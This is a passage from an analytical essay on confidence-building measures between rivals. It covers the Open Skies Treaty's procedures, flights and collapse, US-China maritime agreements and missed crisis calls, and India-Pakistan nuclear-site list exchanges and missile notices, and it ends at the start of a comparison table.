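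Secrecy also had military value. It protected airfields from being located and bombed, and it could lead a rival to overestimate a small bomber force. A weak force therefore has more to lose from exposure than a strong one, a problem Coe and Vaynman identify for arms control in general. Openness would also have helped Moscow somewhat, since a better-informed Washington would have been less likely to panic. But that benefit was speculative, and overflights were almost certain to improve the target lists for American bombers.

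By 1989 the United States could photograph Soviet bases from orbit, so aircraft would reveal much less that was new. Gorbachev's government also had less use for secrecy. Bush called the proposal a test of whether Soviet policy had really changed, as Sokov recounts in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). He also wanted to regain the initiative on arms control from Gorbachev, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021).

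NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on an Open Skies treaty in February 1990. By the time it was signed, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved. Ratification took most of another decade, mainly because Russia, Ukraine and Belarus were slow. According to Sokov, many Russians still thought the treaty would legalize spying. In the meantime, the signatories made about 400 trial flights. These were voluntary because the articles in provisional force did not require states to accept flights. Sokov thinks the trials helped persuade Moscow that the treaty was useful, at a time when Russia's fleet of surveillance satellites was shrinking.

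### One flight, from request to photographs

Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may make over others. The passive quota was 42 each for the United States and for Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. It was 12 for countries such as France and Germany, and 2 for Portugal. Flights between any two parties had to balance, so when the first distribution allowed France three flights over Russia and Belarus, they were allowed three over France. The parties renegotiate the distribution every autumn in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which meets in Vienna and decides by consensus.

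The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), which reproduces the text, and the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) set out the procedure. A Canadian flight over Russia would have gone like this:

1. At least 72 hours before its team arrived, Canada sent Russia the names of the team, the type of aircraft, the airfield it wanted to use and the approximate length of the flight. It told all the other parties at the same time.
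2. Russia acknowledged the request within 24 hours and said whether it would insist on supplying the aircraft itself.
3. When the Canadians landed, Russian officers checked that covers still closed the camera openings. The crew could remove these covers only from outside the plane, so it could not take photographs on the way. The Russians could also inspect the aircraft and its sensors.
4. Canada submitted its route at least 24 hours before take-off, and Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes. If they had not agreed within eight hours, Canada could call off the flight without using up any of its quota.
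5. Russian monitors flew on board, with one at each station from which the crew controlled a sensor. The pilot flew straight between the declared points and did not circle over any single place. The team had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.
6. The crew could not transmit images from the air. Officials from both sides watched as the film went into sealed containers, and each country received a set. Canada sent every party a report within seven days of leaving, and any of them could then buy copies of the photographs.

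Russia could object to a route because of weather, the condition of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it could not declare any place off limits. If it prohibited a flight, it had to explain why in writing to all the parties. The treaty's one geographical exception, which later caused a great deal of trouble, required aircraft to stay ten kilometres away from the border of any neighbouring state outside the treaty.

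The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors may capture. Their ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate, may be no finer than 30 centimetres for still and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. A camera captures finer detail the lower it flies, so each one has a minimum height, which experts from any party can help check when they certify the aircraft. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can recognise a tank, a gun or a fighter aircraft but not the electronic equipment fitted to it. Every sensor must be of a type that all parties can buy, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals.

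The Congressional Research Service points out that the 72 hours' notice gives the host time to suspend sensitive activities. Three days are enough to move a prototype into a hangar but not to hide an army massing for an invasion, so the notice only partly undermines the treaty's purpose.

### What aircraft added to satellites

American satellites already captured more than the treaty's cameras could, and in 1992 most analysts expected the flights to give Washington little new information. The treaty mainly benefited the many European states that had no reconnaissance satellites. Previously, if Washington told them that Russian forces were gathering somewhere, they could only decide whether to believe it. Under the treaty, they could send a plane to look, or join another country's flight if they did not own a plane.

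Aircraft also have some practical advantages over satellites. They can fly beneath cloud and at times a government chooses, while a satellite follows a fixed orbit. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, observed that governments classify the photographs less strictly than satellite images, so diplomats can use them in negotiations. The observing and observed states hold copies of the same pictures, so neither can easily accuse the other of forging them. Officers from rival armed forces also spend several days together on each mission, although the value of that contact is hard to judge.

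According to the Carnegie Endowment, Washington valued the treaty mainly for openness as a principle and for leadership within its alliance, whereas Moscow, whose reconnaissance satellites were weaker, had more interest in the photographs themselves.

### Fifteen hundred flights

Russia made the first official flights in August 2002, over Britain and Germany. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Treaty on Open Skies*, dates the 500th flight to August 2008 and the 1,000th to August 2013, with between 95 and 100 flights in each year it counts from 2009 to 2013. By October 2019 the parties, by then 34, had made more than 1,500 flights.

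Almost a third of the flights went over Russia and Belarus, partly because NATO members had agreed not to inspect each other. According to a count by the researcher Alexander Graef that Sokov cites, the United States made 181 flights over Russia and Belarus between 2002 and its withdrawal from the treaty, while Russia made 77 over the United States. Russia sent most of its flights over Europe. The United States used few of the flights it was entitled to. In 2009 it made only 13 flights, 12 of them over Russia.

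The most important test of the flights themselves came in 2014. After Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, the Ukrainian government invited extra flights outside the quotas, and the United States and its allies used them to monitor activity near the Russian border. Sokov counts this as one of the treaty's successes, and for allies without satellites it probably was. But these flights needed only Ukraine's consent. In April 2014 Russia cancelled an American flight over the Russian side of the border, where most of the troops that worried other governments were.

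By the end of 2018, the flights over Ukraine had become partly a form of political support. On 6 December, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States made an extra flight there and said it wanted to show its commitment to Ukraine's defence. Observers thought the plane had probably not flown near the contested areas, so it may have collected little useful information about them.

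### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Neither was a party to the treaty, so from 2010 Russia applied the ten-kilometre rule and refused flights along its border with them. The United States and its allies considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its own territory, which was arguably a violation as well. The commission in Vienna could not settle the dispute by interpreting the text, because one side would have had to change its position on whether the regions were part of Georgia.

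In 2017 this quarrel spread to all 34 parties. Georgia blocked agreement on the following year's quotas, and no regular flights took place anywhere in 2018 (Davis 2021, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*). Under the treaty, the previous year's distribution of quotas is supposed to continue when the parties cannot agree about a particular state, but the flights stopped anyway. Russia offered to lift its restriction if Georgia would accept Russian flights again, but the offer failed. The parties agreed on slightly different quotas that October, and regular flights resumed in 2019.

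The second dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a small, heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, saying that a 1,500-kilometre Polish flight that April had endangered civil air traffic. The treaty sets maximum flight distances by airfield, including 5,000 kilometres for flights from Kubinka, near Moscow. Other parties said the new limit violated the treaty and reduced coverage of an important area. Russia replied that its observers got much thinner coverage of Alaska, where the United States had also imposed a limit. That reply had some merit as a complaint about fairness, but it did not address the legal objection.

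In 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over part of a large exercise, Tsentr-2019. It cited heavy air traffic and said that the United States had declined an alternative time. The safety concern may have been real, since military exercises involve many aircraft. But observers have the strongest reason to fly over large exercises, so the treaty loses much of its value if hosts can close the airspace over them.

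### How the United States came to leave

In 2017 the United States answered Russia's restrictions with some of its own. It limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two American air bases. Russia complained that tired crews endangered flight safety, and barred American planes from three of its airfields. In 2018 the United States temporarily refused to approve new digital cameras on Russian aircraft. Each step was modest, but each made the treaty slightly less useful and gave its opponents another grievance to cite.

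Davis notes that the State Department's public compliance reports had expressed serious concerns since 2005 without formally finding Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration drafted in full, formally found a violation. Sokov, who puts most of the blame on Washington, argues that American officials expected Russia to accept every American interpretation and never treated Russian complaints as legitimate. He points out that some disputes were resolved, including one over the minimum altitude for flights above Chechnya, and that the State Department itself described others as matters of interpretation. His criticism of the diplomacy is fair, though by his own account Russia was slow to offer compromises. Russia did not allow a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad until February 2020, months after reports that President Trump intended to leave the treaty.

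American officials also thought the exchange had become unequal. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal in May 2020, he cited Russia's violations and said Moscow appeared to be using the photographs to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe.

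Sokov observes that this was essentially the Soviet argument of 1955. In both cases, the government that expected to learn less from the flights thought its rival would gain too much from them. The American version is harder to accept because, by 2020, anyone could buy commercial satellite pictures sharper than the treaty permitted. Some American officers replied that better cameras might help Russia make up for its weak satellites. That is plausible, since a plane can fly under cloud and its crew can choose when to go, but Pompeo did not say what Russia had learned from the flights that it could not have learned in other ways.

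The age of the American aircraft made it easier for the United States to leave the treaty. They were so old that in 2017 it completed only 64 per cent of its scheduled flights over Russia. In May 2018 the Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, wrote to a senator that the treaty was still in the country's "best interests" and asked for newer planes, but he left office at the start of 2019. The administration later concluded that new sensors would only add to the distrust. American satellites would continue to provide most of what it wanted to know about Russia.

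European allies had more to lose from an American withdrawal. Twelve governments, ten of them in NATO, said they shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would continue to apply the treaty. A group of retired European commanders and ministers warned that Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, while American planes could no longer fly over Russia. The United States left on 22 November 2020, after the six months' notice the treaty required.

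### How Russia came to follow

Moscow did not immediately decide to leave. The Foreign Ministry said in May 2020 that the treaty was useful to all its members, and two Russian experts, Yevgeni Buzhinski and Oleg Shakirov, argued for staying because only 14 per cent of Russia's flights had gone over the United States. But in June Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said access to American territory had been the key condition for Russia's ratification.

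Data-sharing then became the main issue. Every party had the right to buy any photograph, which served the United States and Russia equally while both were members. After the United States left, most of the remaining parties were its allies. Russia feared that they would give Washington their photographs of Russia when Russia could no longer get any of the United States. It also feared that they would keep Russian planes away from American bases in Europe. In a note of 22 December 2020, Russia gave the other members until 1 January to make a legally binding promise not to do either.

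Sixteen European governments rejected Russia's ultimatum but offered to keep talking. The promises Russia demanded would have added little, because the treaty already restricted the photographs to its members and forbade them to close any territory. The Carnegie Endowment also argued that American satellites already gave Washington most of what the photographs could show, and that Russia could easily expose any country that refused it a flight. It concluded that Moscow cared more about equal status than about security, but criticised the Europeans for waiting to see what would happen instead of taking the Russian complaint seriously.

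The evidence mostly supports this view, since by leaving Russia lost its flights over Europe, which were the great majority of its flights. But the worry about sharing had some basis, because nobody can check whether one ally has quietly passed a photograph to another, and a written promise would not have changed that.

A last chance came when Joe Biden became president. He had condemned the US withdrawal as a candidate, and Russian officials said they might reconsider if the United States clearly signalled that it would return. But they ruled out any special procedure to make this easier, and Biden lacked the two-thirds Senate majority that rejoining would normally have required. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message", as Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. In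 May it told Russia that the United States would not rejoin. Russia gave notice on 18 June and left on 18 December 2021.

The Trump administration seems to have wanted to leave the treaty whatever Russia did. Judging by its own statements, Russia would have liked both powers to stay, but it preferred leaving to staying without the United States. Once the United States had left, probably only its return would have kept Russia in.

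In late 2020, well before it formally left the treaty, Russia stopped flying over other countries and introduced quarantine rules that made timely visits by foreign teams almost impossible. The treaty was therefore almost useless for observing Russian territory during 2021, when Russian forces were gathering around Ukraine.

### What the remaining 32 parties do

The treaty is still in force for 32 states. Their commission meets monthly in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and they held their fifth review conference in October 2025. They also continue to conduct flights. In July 2025, a Spanish team flew over Bosnia and Herzegovina in a Romanian plane with colleagues from Portugal, Romania and the Benelux countries, according to EMAD's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an 'Open Skies' Observation Flight* (2025).

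The treaty now seems to serve little military purpose. Of its 32 parties, 28 belong to NATO, and the other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus says it wants to stay, but it relied on Russia for aircraft and trained staff. When it asked Germany and Romania about leasing a plane, they replied that dialogue was impossible under current conditions, according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA (*MFA*, 2025). A Belarusian diplomat told the review conference that the US and Russian withdrawals had reduced the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent.

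Continued flights at least keep crews trained and equipment certified in case the larger powers want to return. Some researchers have suggested using the planes for environmental monitoring and disaster relief. Germany used its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph flood damage in 2021, though outside the treaty.

### How the overflights score

| Period | Legal survival | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
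| 1955–91 | No treaty | None | None |
| 1992–2001 | Signed but not in force | About 400 voluntary trial flights | Not established |
| 2002–13 | In force | Regular, reaching about 100 flights a year | Plausible for states without satellites |
| 2014–20 | In force; the United States left in November 2020 | Continued except in 2018, with growing restrictions | Some independent evidence on Ukraine; little sign that it restrained Russia |
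| Since December 2021 | In force for 32 states, without the United States or Russia | Some flights, none over Russia or the United States | Very little on the danger between the two powers |

The treaty's effect is the hardest part to judge. There is no well-known case of a flight dispelling a false alarm, but a government that sees nothing unusual in photographs of a neighbour's bases has no reason to announce it. If the treaty reduced danger, it probably did so through many uneventful flights in the years before 2014, when few people in Europe expected a major war. When the danger grew, Russia had more to hide and a stronger reason to restrict the flights.

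## The same measures between other rivals

The American and Soviet measures may have lasted only because the two powers were evenly matched and had global navies and enormous nuclear arsenals. Two later rivalries help test that explanation. The United States and China copied much of the naval model starting in 1998, but China has repeatedly cancelled talks or declined to answer calls. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, despite fighting each other several times in that period.

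### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. A consultant to the American delegation, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023, recalls that the Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War connotations. The MMCA adopted the annual private review, hosted by each country in turn, but left out the ship-to-ship signals and the detailed rules of conduct, so it did not settle what the meetings were for. According to Redden and Saunders, the Americans wanted to work out practical procedures for crews, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

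The rules came sixteen years later. In April 2014, at a meeting the Chinese navy hosted in Qingdao, 21 Pacific navies confirmed that they would use the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of standard signals and safety procedures that a regional working group had first introduced in 2000. The code is voluntary, and the navies that wrote an earlier version said they would not arbitrate disputes about it. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour, which took its ban on aiming guns, missile radars and torpedo tubes from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In September 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft, and since then American and Chinese crews have had, on paper, roughly the same rules as American and Russian ones.

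The two countries' presidents have also had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. To use the defence telephone link, one side must request a call in advance and the other must accept. That is adequate for a scheduled conversation between ministers but of little use in the first hour after a collision.

### Unanswered calls and cancelled talks

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise and say it was a mistake. Jiang did not speak to Clinton for a week, and China suspended military contacts.

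The next test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew many senior Chinese officers, but for hours none of them took his calls.

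Jervis's account of chicken offers one explanation for why Chinese officials didn't answer calls in 1999 and 2001, since a player who can't be reached can't be talked into giving way. Another is that Chinese leaders decide collectively, so an official who answered before they had agreed on a position would have had nothing safe to say. Both explanations fit the two cases. The second is less alarming about China's intentions, but it gives about as little reason to hope that a telephone call could stop an escalation.

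The MMCA was more useful than the telephones in 2001. Pedrozo notes that the two sides discussed the collision at a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September and at a working group in Beijing in December. Most other military contacts stayed suspended for more than a year, largely because the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, restricted them. China suspended contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

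At least one attempt appears to have succeeded. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Chinese general Li Zuocheng to say that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021. Li took both calls. Milley later told the Senate that he had called to calm the Chinese, who in this case were the side that needed information. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how frightened it was or how much the calls helped.

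The most deliberate suspension followed US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled a planned call between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings, and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime, migration and climate. Washington wanted all of these activities, and none of them was connected with Pelosi's visit.

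In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, but China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. In June the new minister, Li Shangfu, who was still under American sanctions, declined to meet Austin in Singapore.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the military channels when they met in California in November 2023, and the MMCA talks resumed in April 2024. But in November 2024 the Chinese defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in a year, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. The MMCA talks still continued during the trade war of 2025. Their working group met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April, just as President Trump announced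 sweeping tariffs. China therefore does not cancel the talks in every quarrel, and when it has cancelled them, the reason has usually been Taiwan.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. They would sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The report also covers the AI incident channel agreed at the same summit.

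Officials then met twice in November. On 2 and 3 November a working group on crisis communication discussed "additional channels" in Washington, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry counted it as the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). From 18 to 20 November the MMCA delegations met in Shanghai and reviewed how crews had applied the 2014 rules that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing talks on the memorandum. It is unclear whether the two sides have signed it since.

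All of this happened while relations between the two presidents were unusually warm. The new arrangements have yet to go through a dispute over Taiwan.

### Why the naval model travelled badly

The United States and China disagree about where foreign forces may lawfully operate. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has an exclusive economic zone, generally up to 200 nautical miles wide, in which it controls fishing, minerals and other resources. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign navies may sail, fly, survey and spy there as they may on the high seas. China holds that military surveillance in its zone is a hostile act that it may restrict. The worst incidents have happened in China's zone, including the 2001 collision and a March 2009 incident in which Chinese vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*.

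A rule about how to behave during surveillance helps two countries that both want to carry it out, but it has a drawback for a country that wants the surveillance to end. American patrols are risky partly because of how Chinese pilots and captains respond to them, and if that risk fell, the United States could run more patrols without taking on more risk overall. Chinese officials have reportedly compared such rules to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. Li Shangfu made a similar argument in Singapore in 2023, saying that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters.

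The argument is self-serving but not foolish. Redden and Saunders read the harassment as an example of what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side tries to make the other change course by raising the risk of an accident that neither wants. They think Beijing judged that the Americans cared more about the safety of their crews and that an incident probably wouldn't escalate. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about the safety of its people too, but added, "we care about national security more". A government with these priorities has a reason to sign safety rules, because signing makes it look responsible, and a reason to break them selectively.

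The pattern of incidents supports this reading. Chinese crews dealt with the US Navy cooperatively and professionally during anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, far from home. If poor seamanship or ignorance of the rules had caused the trouble near China, similar trouble should have occurred on those patrols too.

In 2012 Redden and Saunders found that the main Soviet motives for an agreement (fear of escalation, comparable surveillance by both sides and a thaw in relations) were too weak in China's case. They thought this might change over the next ten to fifteen years as China's navy and overseas interests grew. Much of that period has passed. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its intelligence ships have operated off Hawaii and Alaska. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to the autumn of 2023,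 more than in the previous decade.

So a larger navy did not produce restraint by itself. One likely reason is that China benefits from American restraint without having to reciprocate. American officials regard foreign surveillance in an exclusive economic zone as lawful, so American crews generally leave Chinese intelligence ships alone. In 1970 Soviet surveillance ships faced harassment, which gave Moscow an incentive to reach an agreement that could end it. Redden and Saunders list harassing Chinese ships as one way the United States could create a similar incentive, but they warn that it would damage the norms of safe conduct that Washington is trying to defend.

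Risky intercepts then became less frequent. American commanders noticed the change by early 2024, within about two months of the meeting between Biden and Xi and before the MMCA talks had resumed. That timing suggests that an instruction from senior leaders caused most of the decline. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, had said of the Chinese crews that "they've been directed to be more aggressive". If crews are following such orders, complaining to their admirals would confirm that the orders are being carried out.

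### Would a full incidents agreement help?

Pedrozo worked in the Pentagon while the MMCA was being negotiated and later advised on investigations under it. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, his 2012 paper, gives several reasons against a U.S.-China version of the 1972 agreement, some much stronger than others.

The disagreement over law is the most serious objection. Moscow and Washington both wanted wide freedom of navigation, so they could argue about distances while agreeing on where ships could go. Pedrozo predicted that China would use negotiations to demand that American ships and aircraft keep a fixed distance from its coast, and would then try to widen that distance until surveillance stopped. The second strong objection is that after 2001 China shifted much of the harassment from naval vessels to fisheries and ocean-survey agencies, and then to cargo ships and trawlers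 acting on the government's behalf. An agreement between navies would not have applied to the two cargo ships that stopped in front of the *Impeccable*.

Other parts of Pedrozo's case against an agreement have become less convincing. He argued that it would flatter China's navy, then a regional force with no aircraft carriers, and could help its admirals win a larger budget. China now has three carriers, so its admirals evidently did not need an agreement to get funding. Pedrozo also objected that a Cold War instrument would define the relationship as hostile. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, had made a similar point in 2011, saying that the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions were enough. Pedrozo added that China had broken other promises at sea, including one to warn Japan before doing research in its waters. Those breaches are a reason to expect little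 from an agreement, but they hardly show that it would do harm.

The governments partly tested this argument two years later, when they adopted the 2014 rules. The United States did not agree to stay a fixed distance from the Chinese coast, and the memorandum did not change either side's position on the exclusive economic zone. Pedrozo's fear of a bad bargain therefore proved too pessimistic, but the expectation that rules would not stop the harassment was more accurate.

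In 2007, Admiral Timothy Keating, then the nominee to lead the Pacific Command, suggested negotiating a full agreement. The retired admirals Eric McVadon and Sam Bateman have also supported one. The article for the U.S. Naval Institute makes the most developed recent case. It concedes that nearly all the necessary rules already exist and argues for changing their status and how the two sides handle complaints.

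An agreement's status matters, on this view, because the 1972 agreement bound the two governments, while the MMCA and the 2014 memorandum are arrangements between defence ministries. When China's leaders want to punish Washington, they order the ministry to stop talking. They might find it more awkward to interrupt an agreement concluded in their own name. The Soviet and American navies also kept their complaints private. An American diplomat recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Today the Pentagon often releases video of dangerous intercepts, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit fault once the video is public.

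The point about privacy seems right, although if quiet complaints achieve nothing, releasing video at least shows allies what is going on. The point about status is weaker. Washington had a government-level agreement with Moscow in 1985, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still postponed that year's naval review from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Leaders who order the harassment could also order a delegation to stay at home, whatever the agreement's status. A stronger agreement might shorten the interruptions, but it would not give China a reason to want American patrols to be safe.

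### India and Pakistan

In the years after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistani officials worried that India would do the same to their enrichment plant at Kahuta. This fear led India and Pakistan to sign an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material.

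Each 1 January, diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad simultaneously exchange lists of the sites covered, with their latitude and longitude. The lists are secret and there are no inspections, so a government can leave out a site it wants to hide. After the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of doing so. But omitting a site leaves it less protected, because the other side has made no specific promise about a site it was never told of.

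The yearly list is the confidence-building part of the agreement, since the ban on attacks restricts what each side may do in a war.

In February 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, their prime ministers met in Lahore, and officials signed a memorandum promising notice of ballistic missile tests. A formal agreement followed in October 2005. It requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window, and launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres, and impact areas at least 75 kilometres, from the border and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The American and Soviet agreement of 1988 has no distance rule. India and Pakistan had more need of one, because a missile can cross between them in a few minutes and a crew would have almost no time to see where it was going.

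When the leaders met in Lahore, Pakistani soldiers were already taking up positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control. The fighting that followed, from May to July 1999, killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. The memorandum did not prevent it, and the good feeling at Lahore may have made the Indian army less watchful. The two governments still exchanged their lists the next January.

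The 2002 exchange was a harder test. Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the border. India recalled its high commissioner, the equivalent of an ambassador. From 1 January 2002, it also stopped trains and buses between the two countries and closed its airspace to Pakistani airliners. The two governments still exchanged their lists of nuclear sites that same day.

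They also gave notice of missile tests during the standoff, although only the Lahore memorandum called for this at the time. India announced a test of its Agni missile in January 2002. Pakistan tested three types of missile within a few days in late May, when war seemed closest. These tests were clearly meant to impress India, and Pakistan said it had told India about them beforehand.

Pakistan also gave India notice of a missile test in 2019, when relations between them were deteriorating. That February, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir, and the two air forces fought the next day. In August, India ended the special constitutional status of the part of Kashmir it controls, and Pakistan expelled the Indian high commissioner and suspended trade. Pakistan then tested a short-range Ghaznavi missile on 29 August, and the Indian foreign ministry confirmed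 that Pakistan had given notice under the 2005 agreement. This is better evidence than most of the American and Russian record provides, because the confirmation came from the country that received the notice.

The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles or accidents with conventional missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies' directors of military operations have a hotline for such emergencies, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. Pakistan did not fire back, perhaps because relations were fairly calm that month and a single missile did not look like an attack. This was the most dangerous known case of either country failing to notify the other, and India was not trying to deceive Pakistan.

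### May 2025 and the lists of 2026

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed the two countries' shared rivers since 1960 and stayed in force through several wars. It also expelled Pakistani military attachés and closed the main land crossing. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines and stopped trade with India. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones.

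Pakistan tested an Abdali ballistic missile on 3 May, between the attack and the Indian strikes. Whether it gave India the required notice is unclear from public accounts. The army hotline stayed open, but the Indian director of military operations said Pakistan had brusquely rejected an Indian attempt to explain the first strikes. Three days later the Pakistani director called back, and the two agreed to cease fire that afternoon.

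Neither country is known to have attacked a nuclear site. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected weapons store in the Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. This apparent restraint is only weak evidence that the 1988 agreement had an effect, because an attack would have risked fallout on the attacker's own people, worldwide condemnation and a nuclear reply even if the two countries had never exchanged lists of their nuclear sites.

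On 1 January 2026 India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th year in a row, although there had been no high commissioner in either capital since 2019 and the Indus Waters Treaty was still suspended. The exchange is easy to keep going because it requires only a junior diplomat to deliver an envelope in each capital. Timing has also helped, because the fighting at Kargil in 1999 and the clashes of 2019 and 2025 ended months before the next lists were due. Only the 2002 exchange took place while the armies faced each other.

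### What stopped and what went on

| Crisis | Suspended, refused or unanswered | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| US-China, 2001 | Calls in the first hours; most military contacts | MMCA meetings in September and December |
| India-Pakistan, 2001–02 | Trains, buses, overflights | Lists of nuclear sites; missile notices |
| India-Pakistan, August 2019 | Trade; high commissioners | Missile notice; the next list |
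| US-China, 2022–23 | MMCA meetings, policy talks, calls between commanders and ministers | The 2014 rules, formally; crews often ignored them |
| India-Pakistan, 2025 | Water treaty, trade, overflights, visas | Army hotline; the next list |

Governments in both rivalries tended to suspend the measures they thought the other side wanted more. China suspended military talks, which it believed mattered more to the United States, and India suspended its river treaty with Pakistan, which lies downstream. India and Pakistan kept exchanging missile notices and lists of nuclear sites, which protect the sender too, as do the launch notices that Washington and Moscow kept in 2023.

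A second possible explanation is that messages continue when meetings stop because they attract less attention. A delegation that meets the enemy makes news, and cancelling its trip is an easy and visible protest, whereas few people notice a diplomat delivering an envelope. This probably matters, but it cannot be the main reason. China refused several telephone calls, which are only messages, and in 2001 it attended two MMCA meetings within months of the collision, when it had a grievance of its own to press.

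India's treatment of the water treaty only partly fits this pattern. In August 2025, while the treaty was suspended, India warned Pakistan of dangerous floods. The warnings helped only Pakistan, so self-protection does not explain them, though India would have faced heavy criticism if it had kept quiet and people had drowned. India called the warnings humanitarian and sent them through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commission, which let it share the information while preserving the political signal of the suspension.

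The Chinese case adds the most to the American and Soviet record. Moscow withheld some measures as bargaining chips and evaded others, but by 1972 it wanted encounters at sea to be safer. China wants American patrols to end, and it has often seen safer encounters as a benefit to those patrols. Better telephone links and more frequent meetings would not remove that objection.

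## Whether long survival shows that a measure is robust

Most of the measures that rivals agreed on between 1963 and 2005 formally remain in force, and several have outlasted every treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces. Their survival does not by itself show that they would work in almost any rivalry, because a measure can also last when nobody gains anything by ending it or when the conditions it depends on have never really changed.

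A fair comparison includes measures that failed as well as those that survived, including one that had many advantages. From 2011 NATO and Russia shared radar data on aircraft near their borders, mainly to detect hijacked airliners. According to Alberque and colleagues, centres in Warsaw and Moscow combined data from stations as far apart as Murmansk and Ankara, and the two sides practised interceptions together three years in a row. The system closed in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

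| Measure | Legal survival | Operation | Effect | What it revealed | Who bore the cost | How it ended or lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
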